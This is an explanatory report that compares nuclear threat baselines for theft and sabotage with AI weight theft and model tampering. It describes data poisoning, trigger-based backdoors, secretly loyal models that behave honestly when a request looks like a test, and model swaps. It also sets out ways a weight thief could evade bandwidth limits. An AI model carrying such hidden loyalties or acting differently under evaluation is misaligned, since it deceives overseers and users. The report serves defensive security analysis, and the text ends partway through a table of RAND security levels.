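# Separate threat baselines for stealing AI model weights and for tampering with AI models

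## What are threat baselines, weight theft and model tampering?

A threat baseline is an official description of the attackers that a protected site must be able to defeat, including their number, knowledge, tools and any help from insiders. Nuclear regulators have used threat baselines for decades, and they distinguish attackers who want to steal nuclear material from attackers who want to damage the site that holds it. Companies that develop AI models similarly worry that someone might copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), or covertly change the model or the data and code that produce it.

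Suppose the same developer suffers both weight theft and model tampering. In the first case, an attacker breaks into the company's servers and copies the finished weights to a machine abroad. The developer still has its model, and customers get the same answers as before, but the developer no longer controls who runs the model. The attacker can use it without paying or being watched, and can train away its safeguards.

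In the second case, an attacker alters part of a dataset that the next model will train on, but steals nothing. The developer can no longer say what its own model will do, and will probably test and sell that model without knowing that anything is wrong.

Information security has long had names for these two losses. The first developer has suffered a loss of confidentiality and the second a loss of integrity. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a rulebook from the US standards institute NIST, takes its definitions of both terms from federal law. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". A third security goal, availability, means keeping a system running, and neither of the two attackers above threatens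 it.

NIST also defines low, moderate and high impact separately for each goal, which makes sense because the impacts can differ widely. A published railway timetable isn't secret, but quietly changing it can strand a lot of people. Some AI models are in the same position. DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights and there is nothing to steal. Yet *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" tampered with the model by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which gave users a way around its safeguards.

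### Why the regulator describes the attacker first

In nuclear security, a threat baseline is called a design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the method for governments in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Its glossary defines the term as the attributes and characteristics of insiders or outsiders "who might attempt unauthorized removal or sabotage", against which a site designs and evaluates its protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. They apply to commercial power reactors and to Category I fuel cycle facilities, which hold at least 5,000 grams of weapons-usable material, as calculated by the US formula.

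The IAEA's template for a threat baseline is a form with entries for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons and explosives, their willingness to kill or die, their skill with malware, their reach into the supply chain, and the kind of insider who might help them. It has no entries for security measures such as fences, cameras or guards. The IAEA asks for a combination of traits that could really occur, and warns against giving one imaginary attacker the most extreme trait of every known group.

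The regulator then gives the description to the operator, the company that runs the site. The operator works with the regulator to turn it into attack scenarios for its own buildings and computers. The operator then designs defences that would defeat those attacks and describes them in a security plan. The regulator checks the plan against the original description, and where the rules require approval, the operator can run the site once the plan is approved.

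Defining the attacker before choosing defenses lets each site prepare in its own way. A reactor and a fuel plant have different weak points, and the operator knows them better than the regulator does, so the IAEA expects money to go further when each site plans its own protection against specific attackers. Defining the attacker also helps settle what the NRC's *Threat Assessment* page describes as "how much physical protection is enough", since the answer depends on who might attack. It also divides responsibility, because the operator must handle attackers up to a set level of capability, and the state bears the main burden above that level.

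The IAEA also tells governments to keep an attacker on the list even if existing defences would stop them, which matters a good deal for AI. If the attacker were left off, the operator would no longer be obliged to keep those defences and could remove them. The threat description therefore has to be based on what attackers might want and be able to do, before anyone considers the defences.

Instead of using a design basis threat, governments can take what the IAEA calls the prescriptive approach, in which the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and gives operators a list of measures to install. This requires less expertise from both the regulator and operators, and the IAEA suggests it mainly for sites where a successful attack would do less damage. The design basis threat is more demanding and is meant for sites where a security failure would have severe consequences.

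The method's weakness is that any gap in the regulator's threat description carries over into operators' plans. If the description covers only theft, operators will write scenarios about theft, and a plan can pass review without anyone having considered an attacker who does damage without stealing anything. Nuclear regulators guard against this by naming both theft and sabotage. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* noted that the US has a separate design basis threat for theft.

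### Where copying does harm and where altering does harm

Knowing how developers make a model helps show whether the same gap could open in AI. They begin with pre-training data, a very large body of text and code scraped largely from public sources, and train a network until it predicts such material well. In post-training, they then use smaller and mostly private datasets, such as worked examples and human ratings of answers, to teach the model how to behave. They rely on code throughout, to filter the data, run the training and later serve the model to users. During training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a particular point. They release a late checkpoint once it has passed its tests.

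| What the attacker reaches | Harm from copying it | Harm from altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Small, since most of it is public already, though the selection has commercial value | The model can learn hidden behaviour, and the attacker may never have to enter the company |
| Post-training data | Rivals learn how the developer shapes behaviour | The attacker shapes behaviour more directly, but usually needs inside access |
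| Code | Rivals get the developer's methods, and attackers learn how the data filters work | Training slows down or goes wrong, or the filters let bad data through |
| Checkpoints | The thief has a working model, finished or partly trained | Later training continues from the altered copy |
| Released model | The thief can run and modify it freely, unless the weights are public anyway | Users get a different model from the one that the developer tested |

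Weight theft does most of its harm late in a model's life cycle, because a thief has to wait until the weights are worth stealing. The thief then has to get a specific set of files out. Tampering can do harm at every stage, and it can start months earlier on web pages that the developer doesn't own. Outsiders may even be able to influence post-training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers may train models on users' thumbs-up ratings, so a group of outsiders could reward bad answers on purpose.

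Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main route for tampering. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A reviewer can find a malicious line in an ordinary program, but a model absorbs poisoned examples into billions of numbers, and the finished weights may show no obvious trace of them.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about cruder attacks on the weights themselves. If an attacker adds random noise to the weights, the model's prediction error jumps, and the developer can spot the jump by comparing the error with that recorded at earlier checkpoints. However, Banerjee says in an earlier blog post that he wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skip this check. He and Aarne make an exception for model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. Careful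 handling of the training data doesn't help in that case, because users never interact with the model trained on it.

The swap targets the same file that a thief would steal, but it requires permission to overwrite the file rather than read it. A company can be strict about read access but lax about write access.

### What tampering can do to a model

Tampering is any covert and unauthorised change to a model or to the data, code or checkpoints that produce it. An executive may be able to approve almost anything, so "unauthorised" should include any secret change outside the developer's own declared process, whatever the rank of the person who orders it.

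Tampering that only makes the model worse is called degradation. For example, an attacker might poison a coding model so that it loses track of long tasks or uses twice the computing power on every answer. The attacker gains only from the developer's loss. Subversion is tampering that makes the model serve the attacker. Its least subtle form is a bias, such as a consistent slant in favour of one government, which evaluators can uncover by asking the model many political questions. Backdoors and secret loyalties are harder to find.

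A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Banerjee's example is a model that writes insecure code whenever it reads the text "var_47" and normal code otherwise. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal in the literature. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals, and requires that operators, auditors and users have not been told about the loyalty. In the fullest version, the attacker supplies only the goal and the model chooses the actions. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* uses this to distinguish secret loyalties from standard backdoors. For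 example, a ministry might ask a model to rank five bids for a contract when the model is secretly loyal to one of the bidders, although its training data contained no instructions about bids. If that bidder is a close second, the model moves it up to first, but it ranks all five honestly if the bid is hopeless or the request looks like a test.

Authors disagree on how much the term "secret loyalty" covers. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, excludes a model that merely drops its safeguards when it reads a password. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is broader and sorts loyalties by how widely they activate (from one password to every conversation) and by how freely the model picks its actions. Under that classification, a model that plants one fixed vulnerability when it sees one fixed phrase, for one government's benefit, has a secret loyalty as well as a backdoor. Using both terms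 seems fine, since "backdoor" refers to when the behaviour appears and "secret loyalty" to whom it serves.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers have already trained the narrow versions into open-weight models in the laboratory, and that these models evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs. The scheming bid-ranker is more speculative, and Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and agency for it. They added that the attack may not need to change, because poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias could give a more capable one a real loyalty.

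Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" only for degradation, which they distinguish from subversion, so they don't count a backdoor as sabotage. In the nuclear rules, radiological sabotage means a deliberate act against a site or shipment that could endanger the public through radiation. A reader who knows the nuclear term will easily assume that "model sabotage" covers the whole AI problem, when it covers only the smaller part. "Tampering" is clearer because it includes both degradation and subversion and has no nuclear meaning.

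### Whether one defence covers both

Banerjee argues that securing the weights isn't enough, since a developer could protect them perfectly against copying and still not know whether someone had altered the model or its training data. The argument is logically sound, but it doesn't yet show that anyone needs a second baseline, because many defences, such as a strong login system, keep out both thieves and tamperers.

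The scenario that opens *AI Integrity* shows how weight theft and model tampering overlap and differ. In late 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials, gain lasting access to its internal systems and learn how its data filters work. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned code that the filters will pass, and the company collects it for its next training run. The resulting coding agent adds subtle security bugs wherever it recognises American software. A weight thief would need much the same access, and better protection against phishing would have stopped either plan. The operatives also steal secret information about the filters. But the weights never leave the company, so an alarm for huge outgoing transfers would not have gone off, and the poisoned code arrives through a channel that the company deliberately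 keeps open.

Banerjee doubts that such a backdoor would survive testing before release, because it would activate in every American codebase and somebody would probably notice. He worries more about a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase, because the operatives could plant that phrase only in codebases they have already penetrated. So the scenario is more useful as an illustration of how the attacks overlap than as a forecast.

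Developers already have something like a baseline for theft. RAND, a US research institute, has published five security levels for protecting weights, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity. Whether this omission is dangerous depends on how much the two attacks differ in practice, especially on whether a developer well prepared for theft is still vulnerable to tampering.

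## How do the nuclear baselines for theft and sabotage differ, and why are there two?

The US baselines for theft and sabotage are two lists in one regulation, section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The lists describe nearly the same attackers. In both, they have military skills, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment or location they have to reach. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, and someone inside helps them. The one visible difference of substance in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, as it stood in July 2026, concerns vehicles. Saboteurs may use them to bring people and equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", meaning the parts of a site with the equipment that prevents a serious release of radiation. The entry for thieves omits those words.

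The lists used to differ more, and the sites that have to meet them still face two quite different problems.

### How the two lists became nearly identical

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed rewriting the rule and showed the old wording beside the new. The final rule followed in 2007 with a few more changes.

| | Sabotage, before 2007 | Theft, before 2007 | Both, since 2007 |
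|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | "Several persons" | A "small group", able to work as two or more teams | A force that can attack as one group, several groups, separate individuals or a mixture |
| Inside help for them | May include one knowledgeable individual | The same | Knowledgeable help, with no number given |
| Insiders acting on their own | One insider, in any job | One individual, or a conspiracy | "An internal threat" |
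| Transport | A four-wheel drive vehicle | Land vehicles | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bombs | A four-wheel drive vehicle bomb | None | Bombs on land or water, perhaps timed with an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The old differences between the baselines fit theft and sabotage fairly well. A bomb is much more useful for wrecking a building than for stealing its contents. Thieves have more to do at once, since they must open a vault and keep a way out, so it makes sense that they could split into teams.

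The most telling entry in the old theft list is a conspiracy of insiders who have detailed knowledge of the site, or items such as small tools, substitute material and false documents. Substitute material and false documents help a thief hide the loss. An insider might swap a container of uranium for one of the same weight, or forge a transfer form, so that nobody notices anything is missing. A saboteur may also hide, but only until the damage happens.

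It's harder to say whether "several persons" meant more people than a "small group" or fewer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule, dropped both phrases as vague and highly subjective. The Commission replaced them with the list of ways a force might attack, and argued that this gave the imagined attackers more flexibility to concentrate on one entrance if it was weakly defended, or come from several sides if that worked better.

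The revision was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2003 the NRC had ordered reactors and Category I sites to prepare for stronger attackers, and the new rule turned the general features of those orders into regulation. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress had also told the NRC to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large explosives and help from several employees. The twelfth factor was the theft or diversion of nuclear material. Diversion usually means that people who lawfully hold the material put it to a forbidden use.

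The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reason for changing the insider threat is less convincing for theft than for sabotage. In 2005 it explained that the old rule described the insider as an individual, and that looser wording would allow for other cases without giving attackers useful details. The old sabotage list did describe an individual, but the theft list already included a conspiracy, so the new wording there removed a detail from public view without obviously widening the threat.

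Under the twelfth factor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that the legal requirements of the two baselines "are the same". It added that the differences are in the adversary characteristics documents, which give specifics such as weapons and ammunition, and in the regulatory guides, which tell operators how to comply. The differences between the theft and sabotage versions of these NRC documents are classified.

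Outsiders therefore can't know how large the differences are. The theft documents might describe twice as many attackers, or they might just add a page on the tools needed to open a vault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2005 proposal gives one small clue. It listed a separate draft guide for each baseline, and the theft guide was classified, while the sabotage guide contained safeguards information, a category of sensitive but unclassified material. This might mean that the theft threat is more formidable, but it might equally reflect the secrecy around anything to do with weapons material.

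The differences can also change without public notice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may revise the adversary documents whenever its threat reviews justify it, and it needs to amend the regulation only if a revision goes beyond the public wording. Terms such as "an internal threat" and "a cyber attack" are broad, so the two baselines could become more different, or identical, without a change to the public rule. The public has also shown little interest in the question. Of the 919 comments the NRC received on its 2005 proposal, about 820 were requests for barriers against aircraft, and it recorded none on the theft factor.

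The two lists are probably alike partly because both describe the largest attacking force that the NRC thinks a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and private guards face legal limits on their weapons whatever they are guarding. The NRC also estimated the size of the force partly from a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks. Only a few known attacks had targeted protected facilities, so there was probably too little evidence to estimate separate numbers for thieves and saboteurs. The attackers' aims still differed, which suggests that separate AI baselines for theft and tampering could also be worthwhile even if they list the same abilities.

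### Who has to defend against which attacker

Having two baselines lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) impose one without the other. Category I fuel cycle facilities must defend against both theft and sabotage, whereas power reactors must defend only against sabotage. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) would keep that division.

The theft baseline does not apply to reactors because of the material they hold. Spent fuel is hard to steal because it is bulky, hot and intensely radioactive, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes most of it as "self-protecting". Its radioactivity also makes it a target for sabotage. Fresh fuel is much less dangerous if damaged, but the risk grows once the operator starts loading it into the reactor. The NRC uses similar reasoning in proposing to let newer reactors keep fresh fuel under lighter rules,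 designed for less sensitive material, until their sabotage defences cover it.

The two kinds of site also practise for different attacks. At Category I sites, the NRC's proposed text would have guards hold exercises to show they can respond to attempted theft or diversion. Reactor guards base their drills on target sets, which are combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would lead to a serious release of radiation. If any one of a reactor's three pumps can keep the fuel cool, a saboteur has to disable all three, whereas a thief at a Category I site only has to find the right container.

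In March 2005 the NRC allowed Duke Energy to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, at its Catawba nuclear plant. On paper, this material counted as weapons-usable. Under the US formula, each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams, so two kilograms are enough to reach the 5,000-gram threshold. The four assemblies met that threshold, so Catawba would legally have had to add defences against thieves to its defences against saboteurs.

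Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered what a thief would have to do. According to the NRC's later description, each fuel assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Plutonium made up less than 6% of the fuel and was spread through a depleted uranium ceramic. At that concentration, a thief would need over 33 kilograms of fuel to obtain two kilograms of plutonium, and would then have to separate the plutonium chemically. The staff concluded that the fuel wasn't attractive to thieves and exempted Catawba from several Category I requirements, including most of those on how a site organises and trains its guards. The NRC's commissioners upheld the decision in June 2005.

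The exemptions were based on the material, which was over the legal threshold but unattractive to thieves, and not on a judgement that thieves near Catawba were weaker than thieves elsewhere. The fuel still had some protection against theft. The Energy Department's secure transport office was responsible for delivering it, and the site's sabotage defences surrounded it afterwards. Once used, the fuel went into the spent fuel pool with the rest and became only a sabotage concern.

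The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later wrote special rules for reactors that use mixed-oxide fuel. In 2026 it proposed to delete the rules because they had never applied to any operator or applicant.

### Measuring attractiveness and measuring harm

The IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection, published in 2011 as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, also separate the two problems, with one chapter on unauthorised removal of nuclear material and another on sabotage. The level of protection against removal depends mostly on how useful the material would be in a bomb, which depends on its type, quantity and enrichment and on whether a reactor has irradiated it. For sabotage, the level depends on how much harm the resulting radiation could do.

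A site can therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other. A store of fresh highly enriched uranium is attractive to thieves, but blowing it up would cause far less contamination than destroying a reactor's cooling. A site that faces both risks has to satisfy both chapters, so the stricter requirement applies wherever they overlap. The IAEA treats theft and sabotage together for transport, where the same vehicle and escort have to deal with both hijackers and bombers.

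The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal would move the rules for theft and sabotage in opposite directions. For theft, it would give more specific duties to operators with Category II material, a grade below Category I. They would have to detect intruders promptly, store the material in a controlled area, delay anyone trying to take it in bulk, and match protection to how attractive the material is. The commission wrote the existing rules for this material in 1979 and had never developed a full set of post-2001 measures for it. This gap matters more now because several new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel.

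Reactor operators must currently protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would replace this sabotage objective with preventing any release of radiation above a set dose limit. If an operator could show that no achievable attack would cause a release above the limit, even if guards and staff did not intervene, most of the reactor security section wouldn't apply. Operators of stand-alone dry cask stores for spent fuel could also choose rules that don't require them to defend against a design basis threat, on the grounds that these sites contain no reactor and the casks are hard to breach.

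Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticized the sabotage half of the proposal and praised the theft half. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that the NRC would be accepting attacks that cause worse radioactive releases than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, mainly to save reactor owners money. The group called the stronger protection for high-assay fuel a "bright spot".

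The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replies in effect that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. That answer is incomplete because the same proposal lets existing operators adopt the looser methods voluntarily. Lyman's comparison sounds more alarming than it is, though. Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation, so a release could be several times larger and still be modest. Whoever is right about the dose limit, the proposal shows that separate baselines let a regulator loosen sabotage rules it thinks are too strict and separately tighten theft rules it thinks are too weak.

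### Getting in and getting out

A saboteur only has to get into the site, while a thief also has to get back out.

In an invented example, attackers set off an alarm at the outer fence and need 300 seconds to reach a room. They need another 60 seconds there, either to wreck the equipment or to collect the material. Getting back past the fence takes 200 seconds. The guards arrive in force 420 seconds after the alarm.

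In this scenario, the same people, with the same weapons and inside help, succeed at sabotage but fail at theft because a thief also has to escape. The saboteur finishes at 360 seconds, and the guards arrive at 420. The thief also has the material in hand at 360 seconds but wouldn't be clear of the fence until 560, so the guards arrive with 140 seconds to spare and block the way out.

If E is the time to enter, T the time for the task, X the time to exit and G the time at which guards arrive, the guards stop the saboteur only when

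G < E + T

and they stop the thief when

G < E + T + X.

Only the thief's line includes exit time. Suppose the site spends its budget on gates that lock behind intruders and add 90 seconds to the way out. The thief then needs 650 seconds to escape, but the saboteur still finishes at 360. If the site instead buys a stronger door to the room, which adds 90 seconds to the way in, the saboteur finishes at 450 seconds and the guards arrive in time to stop both intruders.

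A site that planned only for thieves could leave itself open to sabotage without noticing. For example, it might move its guards to a cheaper post from which they need 500 seconds to respond. The plan would still appear to work because the guards would arrive a minute before any thief got away, but a saboteur would have finished more than two minutes before they arrived.

This gives some support to another of Lyman's objections. The NRC's proposal would let reactors rely on local police or other off-site forces for part of their armed response, or for all of it with the Commission's prior approval. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that police have competing duties and might arrive late. Reactors defend only against sabotage, so they can't count on the attackers' exit time to make up for a slow response. They would need to delay attackers longer on the way in, or have a design that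 stays safe after an attack.

The US Energy Department, which guards the government's stocks of weapons material, distinguishes between denial and containment. Denial means keeping attackers from reaching the target, or at least from finishing what they came to do. Containment means keeping them from leaving with the material. Containment can be enough against a thief, and if it fails, guards and police can still pursue the thief and try to recover the material. Against a saboteur, containment only allows guards to make an arrest after the damage is done. Some attacks on weapons material also require denial, because attackers who reached enough of it might try to set off a crude nuclear device on the spot. Guards would have to stop them as they would a saboteur, even though the target is the same material a thief would take.

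A guard force fast enough to satisfy the formula for sabotage also satisfies the one for theft, which only allows the guards more time. One could therefore object that a separate baseline for theft is unnecessary, and that every site could be required to stop saboteurs instead.

That would work if both attackers went to the same room and needed the same time there, but they often don't. A reactor's cooling pumps may be at the opposite end of a site from anything worth stealing, and defences around the pumps don't protect a vault elsewhere. Task times also differ, because a saboteur may have to disable a whole target set, which takes longer than grabbing one container, or may detonate a vehicle bomb without entering the building. Denial is also expensive, and it would be wasteful to require it wherever someone might steal material that is hard to carry and of little use in a bomb.

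The example also makes the saboteur's job look easier than it is. Wrecking equipment doesn't necessarily release radiation, and any release may come hours later. After 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered reactor operators to plan how they would restore cooling if fire or explosions destroyed large areas of the plant. Under its 2026 proposal, the NRC would count a target set as achievable only if attackers could disable it, staff couldn't repair the situation once guards had dealt with the attackers, and the release would then irreversibly exceed the dose limit. Defenders have a late chance to stop a thief at the fence or on the road, and a similar chance to use the control room to prevent a release after sabotage.

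### The thief who never sets off an alarm

All of this depends on an alarm, which an insider may never trigger. Someone who works with nuclear material every day could take a little at a time, leaving through the same doors and at the same hours as everyone else, so the fence and the armed response would not stop the theft.

Nuclear sites deal with this through material accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator records what arrives and what leaves, measures what is on site at regular intervals, and calculates the difference:

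missing amount = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

In another invented example, a plant starts with 400 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 100 and ships 90, so it should have 410. Staff measure 409.5. The missing half kilogram might be due to theft, material stuck in pipes and filters, or measurement error. If the error on such a calculation is typically around 0.6 kilograms, nobody can tell from this one result which explanation is right.

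Now suppose that an employee takes 100 grams a week and that staff take stock every five weeks. Each count comes up about half a kilogram short, and each shortfall looks like noise. After 50 weeks the employee has five kilograms, a full formula quantity. Managers who looked at each count separately might have missed all ten losses, but they would have had a good chance of noticing if they had added them up. Theft always pushes the total in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out, so ten independent errors of 0.6 kilograms typically add up to about 1.9 kilograms, well short of five.

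The pre-2007 conspiracy entry publicly described an insider who knows how material accounting works and sets out to defeat it. False documents can make the books show less material than the site should have. Substitute material distorts the measurements if staff only count or weigh containers and don't test the contents. A conspiracy helps because a site can assign the records and the measurements to different people so that one dishonest employee can't adjust both.

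Accounting is slow, and it can confirm a loss only after the material is gone. It also doesn't catch saboteurs. An employee who disables a backup pump or alters a safety setting removes no uranium, so the stock still balances.

To guard against insiders of that kind, reactor operators rely on controlling and watching people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would keep requiring an insider mitigation programme, which combines background checks, drug and alcohol testing, cybersecurity and physical protection. If there were a credible threat to a particular site, its operator would also have to apply a two-person rule in vital areas, so that anyone there was always in a colleague's sight.

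## What does it take to steal model weights?

Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original file in place, so material accounting would never catch the theft. It can catch a patient thief at a nuclear plant because stolen uranium is missing from the next count. An AI developer has to notice the copying or stop the copy from leaving.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the founding account of this kind of theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that would help someone reach and copy the weights. These range from cracking passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. According to RAND, attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

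### From finding the file to running it

A thief first has to find a copy of the weights, and there is usually more than one. RAND considers five places where a developer has to protect them: the training system, the research environment, the company's internal services, the public service, and any customer site that runs the model. The easiest copy to steal is probably one that the security team has forgotten about. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A defender can stop a thief at this stage by keeping few copies in closely watched places, and by planting decoy files that no honest employee has a reason to open.

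Next the thief needs permission to read the file, or a way around it. A stolen login or a flaw in outdated software may be enough. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Developers can require a second employee to approve each request for access. Most staff need to use the model but not to read the file, so developers can also have researchers prompt it or train it further through a program that never reveals the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

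The thief then needs the weights in usable form. Developers encrypt stored weights, so a copied file is useless without the key. But the weights normally have to be decrypted in memory before the model can run, and an attacker who controls the server can copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using special hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine, even while the chips are processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't yet ready for production use. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its numbers fit together, but RAND thinks an attacker might work that out from the weights.

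Moving the file out comes next. It can take much longer than the earlier steps, and it is the defender's last good chance.

After that, the thief needs chips to run the model. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a real expense but a small one compared with training. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The developer can do very little at this stage because it has no control over the thief's machines.

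RAND also counts model extraction and distillation, which don't require access to the file containing the weights. In both, an attacker sends the model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct or imitate it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has accused Chinese competitors of copying its models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among them. Guarding the file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only the model's answers, which the company sells.

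### Why the size of the file helps the defender

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and the developer stores each in two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. In general,

transfer time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second.

| What the thief moves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
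|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A model with 30 billion parameters, two bytes each | 60 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 13.3 hours |
| A short note on a training method | 10 kilobytes | Almost nothing | Less than a hundredth of a second |

The transfer time corresponds to the exit time in a nuclear theft. If analysts need two days to investigate an alarm and cut the connection, they have more than two weeks to spare for the full-size model at the slower limit. At the faster speed, the transfer finishes on the first evening, before they can cut the connection.

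Developers call this kind of limit an egress bandwidth control. It is unusually valuable because it works however the thief got in. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits in May 2025. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. Anthropic also found that to set the limits, it had to learn what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other attacks.

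A limit only delays a theft, though, and somebody has to use that time to detect and stop it. A released model may stay unchanged for months, so a thief who raises no alarm can easily wait 18.5 days.

Thieves can also reduce the amount of data they need to move by choosing a smaller model or compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of its size, often with only a modest loss of quality. If the limit applies to each connection separately, thieves can open ten connections and finish in a tenth of the time, so the developer has to cap the total. They can also carry the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which holds 2 terabytes and would fill in just over half an hour at one gigabyte a second. RAND's higher levels therefore include searches for unauthorised devices and a ban on bringing devices near the weights.

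How low the limit on outbound data can be set depends on how much legitimate data the service has to send. A hypothetical busy service sends its customers a million tokens a second at four bytes each, or 32 megabits a second of text. A thief who replaced all of that text with weights would finish in under six days, but customers would immediately notice that they were getting gibberish. Hiding the weights in 1% of the traffic would take about 19 months.

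A developer that has to move its own weights is a harder case. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and presumably has to deliver copies to each. At 10 megabits a second, delivering a new model would take the developer 18.5 days too, so it needs faster routes, which a thief will look for.

This may partly explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work. Others thought they wouldn't stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group for the largest models, provided that the developer counts every route by which the weights could leave.

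It doesn't help protect trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on the ideas behind the models, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

### Why a stolen copy is gone for good

Recovering a stolen model would require finding every copy, and nobody could be sure of having found them all. Thieves who steal a container of uranium, by contrast, no longer have it if the police recover it. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

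An incident in April 2026 shows how stealing weights differs from unauthorised use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had taken the weights, the same response would not have contained the problem.

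A stolen model loses commercial value over time. The thief needs data, chips and skilled people to improve it, and few customers will want it once a competitor sells something better or someone publishes a similar model for free. A copy that can speed up AI research is probably worth most in the first months after the theft, while it can still help the thief catch up.

A model's capacity for harm lasts longer than its commercial value. A model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon can still do so after three better models have come out. That danger falls only when society gets better at stopping the weapon, or when the same help becomes so widely available that one more copy makes no difference. So a developer can't safely relax its protection of an old model just because customers have moved on.

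Anthropic argues that closing other routes to a model makes theft more attractive, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name. As the company checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, anyone who wants the model without safeguards has fewer alternatives to stealing it. The blogger thinks GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If so, there would be much less reason to steal Mythos 5, but the blogger offers no measurements to support this comparison.

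### How RAND turns attackers into security levels

RAND described the attackers before choosing the defences, as a nuclear regulator does. It sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each class as the protection a system needs to withstand it.

| Class | Who is attacking | Level | Some of what RAND adds at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
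| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practical |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
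| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing |
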